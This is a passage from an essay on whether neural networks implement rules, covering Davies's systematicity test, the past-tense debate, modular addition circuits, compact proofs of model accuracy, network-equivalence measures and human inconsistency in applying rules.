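In 1998, Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's doubt about distributed networks puts them in the same class as look-up tables, which also lack common factors. This grouping is counterintuitive because a distributed network uses the same connections for many inputs and can often handle new inputs.

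Schröder proposed a modified criterion and linked it to the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. The free electrons in copper, for example, explain why it conducts both heat and electricity. Similarly, one set of weights could underlie the dispositions to answer 37 to 100 + 50 and to answer thousands of other sums, whereas each entry in a table underlies only one disposition. Schröder also distinguished whether a single rule has effects of its own from whether it is psychologically real. A rule might be psychologically real even if no part of the system corresponds to it alone.

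This fits the neurons that supply slices of an area, because the same group underlies every sum. But a shared structure is not enough to make a rule, because a memorised list can have one too. Early in training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had memorised its training pairs and stored them in one set of shared weights.

The structure must also treat the cases alike, so that one change to it changes all the answers as the rule predicts, which is Davies's condition about revision. Schröder's objection is therefore a good reason not to group together every system that falls short of the strict standard, but his alternative still needs Davies's test to exclude memorised lists.

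### Are rules only approximate descriptions?

An older view is that rules are convenient summaries of what networks do and play no part in causing it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland defended this view in 1986 with a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. It could produce "walked" from "walk" and "felt" from "feel", and it formed past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on. For a time it also made mistakes that children make, such as "bringed". No unit or connection represented a word, an exception or the rule "add -ed". They concluded that a rule might describe the network's behaviour approximately, but an exact account would have to refer to its units and connections.

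In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince replied that the absence of visible rules means little, because the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems shows no rules either. The program describes that computer as exactly as the circuit diagram does, but at a different level.

Pinker and Prince accepted that networks could in principle make rules dispensable. This would be so only if researchers could not match a network's parts to the steps of a program, find states corresponding to the program's intermediate results, or see damage to the network remove one of the program's components. They also argued that this particular network was a poor model of language, since it could not represent certain words and could learn rules that no human language has. They blamed many of its failures on the connectionist design, but the network had only one layer of adjustable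 connections, so its failures are weak evidence about later networks.

In modular addition, the integral only approximates the network's logits, but the network answers with the highest logit, and the errors are too small to change which logit is highest, so its answers follow the rule exactly for all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. Digital computers tolerate small errors similarly, since a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, gets some multiplications wrong, so the rule for multiplication describes even its answers only approximately.

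Exact answers alone do not show that a network contains a rule. The more useful part of Pinker and Prince's reply is therefore their demand that the network have states corresponding to a program's intermediate results. Interchange interventions can now test for such states.

According to Pinker's theory of how people form the past tense, speakers first search their memory for an irregular form and, if they find none, apply a rule that ignores the verb's sound and meaning. McClelland and Patterson argue in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that people do this less uniformly than the theory says. In an experiment by Michael Ramscar, people tended to give the made-up verb "frink" the past tense "frank" when the context suggested a meaning like "drink", but more often chose "frinked" when it suggested a meaning like "blink".

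Albright and Hayes found that people rate the regular past tense of a made-up verb more highly when the verb sounds like a group of real verbs that are all regular, even after allowing for competition from irregular forms. A defender of the rule could answer that meaning affects only the search for irregular forms, but this result is harder to explain in that way. People may therefore apply "-ed" less uniformly than a small transformer performs addition.

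### How long is the shortest proof?

If many detectors amount to one rule, a short description should cover them all. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that "short" can mean having few entities, needing few bits, or being generated by a short program. Counting entities is a poor guide here, because the neurons in Yip and colleagues' main network could be counted individually, giving 512 entities, or grouped by frequency, giving four.

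Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define *co-explanation*, which measures how much better an explanation E predicts n observations together than it predicts them separately:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

The integral scores well on this measure because it predicts that a neuron's output phase is double its input phase, though it does not predict either phase alone. The measure is zero for observations that are unrelated under an explanation, as in a list of independent heuristics.

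Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed these proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The proofs use a network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs. A researcher can always run the network on every input, but one who understands the mechanism may be able to handle many inputs at once. For anything the explanation leaves open, the proof has to use the worst case.

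Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and then copies what it attends to. The researchers compared proofs that use more or less of this explanation:

| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
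|---|---|---|
| runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| also groups together numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2 million |

The savings are possible because the same mechanism handles all the inputs. In a table of unrelated entries, a mistake could be anywhere, so a proof would have to check each one. The tidy set of detectors falls between these two cases. Two different numbers never share both a range and a last digit, so a proof needs to check the 110 detectors but not all 1,000 answers. For the patchwork, the proof would also have to check each gap, overlap and exception.

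Yip and colleagues used their integral in the same way. By examining each neuron once, without running the network on every pair, they proved that the rectangles are within 48 to 70 per cent of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error is much smaller, at 3 to 5 per cent, but any bound below 100 per cent is informative.

Proof length gives a rough count of the separate parts to check, which is more useful here than a yes-or-no verdict. A short proof can be evidence of a compact mechanism, but the lack of one does not show that a network, including a language model, is a bag of heuristics. In the networks that pick the largest number, one pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next. Yet when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind those scores separately, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible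 way, the guarantee became useless. A network with one clear mechanism and a little noise may therefore have no compact proof that anyone can find.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks have equivalent interpretations without needing a description of the algorithm. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for a pair of networks, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by altering components that do not matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer equally often.

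They first tried this on transformers they had built to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it can show that two methods are similar but not the same. On the task about Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits.

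However, two networks with the same bag of heuristics should also score highly on equivalence, so a high score does not show that either follows a single rule. The method could still help if researchers built some reference networks that add by one procedure and others that use a patchwork of heuristics, then measured which kind a language model resembles. They could also compare how a single model handles small and large sums. Sun and Toneva did something similar when they compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of tokens with how it identifies parts of speech.

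The result also depends on the level of description. At the coarsest level, an interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs, so all networks that add correctly are equivalent. At the finest level, it includes every weight, so only identical networks are equivalent. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level, much as Davies defines systematicity relative to a chosen pattern. Neither definition specifies which level or pattern matters for a given purpose.

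### People apply rules unevenly too

People apply rules unevenly to numbers as well as verbs. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that people who can state the rule for even numbers are slow to recognise 798 as even and often mistake it for odd. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday problems. One problem says that Chicago is north of Ali and that Ali turns around, then asks where Chicago is now. The answer is still north, and it would be the same for a painting. But people got 64 per cent of such problems right for distant places like cities and 58 per cent for nearby things like paintings. They got 71 per cent of all the problems right. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problems again, so carelessness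 cannot fully explain the errors.

Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, did poorly on many of the same kinds of problem as people. More accurate models, such as GPT-5.2, which scored 87 per cent, resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed neurons inside models and found that neurons responding to a problem's particular content did more to make the answers resemble people's than neurons responding to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching.

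The conclusion is better supported for models than for people, because the experiment disturbed neurons only in the models. Even for models, it measured how closely their answers resembled human answers, including the mistakes, so it does not show that the neurons for content also produce the models' correct answers.

These findings do not lower Davies's standard, because it sets a condition on causes regardless of how many systems meet it. If a person's quick judgements of odd and even have no common cause, the person lacks tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense, even though they can state it. But it would be unfair to excuse this in people and count it against a network.

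The findings do make uneven answers weaker evidence that a network has no rule. Someone who mistakes 798 for odd may have a mechanism that checks the last digit of every number, but a separate impression from the 7 and the 9 may sometimes outweigh it. The English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied seems to have had a similar conflict between its long-range units and the units that follow the nearest noun.
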